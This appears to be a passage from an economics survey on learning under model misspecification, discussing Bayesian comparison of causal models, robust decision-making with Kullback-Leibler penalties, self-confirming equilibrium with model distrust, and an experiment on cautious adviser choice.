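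Sargent's classical government could survive such a comparison, because its equation describes unemployment and inflation correctly as long as policy stays the same. Spiegler's public could not. With all variances equal to 1, a hundred periods of data on policy, output and inflation would typically shift the odds toward the true graph by a factor of about 160. If the public looked only at how well each graph predicted inflation from policy, the factor would be about 13. That is slower, but the odds against the wrong graph still grow without limit. (At λ = 1, the public's graph makes no false prediction about these variables, so nothing would count against it.)

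Either comparison requires someone to propose the rival model. The classical government would also have to change its policy before the data could favor a rival that includes expectations.

Agents may also lose confidence in a model without having a better one. In Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (2025), the agent fears that none of the models it considers is the true one, and the fear is stronger the worse those models explain past data. Greater fear makes the agent more cautious, which changes the data it generates. If the models explain the new data better, the agent trusts them again and returns to its old behavior, so its actions can cycle instead of settling down.

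A standard way to describe this kind of caution is to let the agent imagine probabilities p that differ from the model's probabilities q. The agent judges each action by the lowest value of

expected payoff under p + θ · K,

where K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from q, as defined earlier, and θ measures trust in the model. A large θ makes it costly to imagine anything far from the model. For example, suppose the model gives an action equal chances of paying 1 and 0. An agent who fully trusts the model values the action at 0.5. With θ = 1, the value falls to 0.38, and the agent would rather have a certain payoff of 0.4.

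In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Formenti (2026) defines an equilibrium for players of this general type, who regard all their models as approximations. Each player chooses cautiously, given a set of beliefs that feedback from play cannot contradict. Better feedback shrinks the set of possible outcomes because it rules out more false beliefs.

Formenti finds that players who distrust their models more do not always stick to familiar actions and so keep more false beliefs. They may doubt what their models predict about familiar actions as well as untried ones, so more distrust can drive them away from their usual choice. The set of possible outcomes changes in a regular way with distrust only under extra conditions, one of which is that players can observe their own payoffs.

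Ambuehl and Thysen's subjects tended to be cautious. When the experimenters withheld the model structures and most of the data, about two thirds chose the adviser whose recommendation had the better worst case, and the rest chose the one whose recommendation had the better best case. The same caution could lead a central bank that fears high unemployment to delay a disinflation, much as it did in Cogley and Sargent's account of the 1970s.
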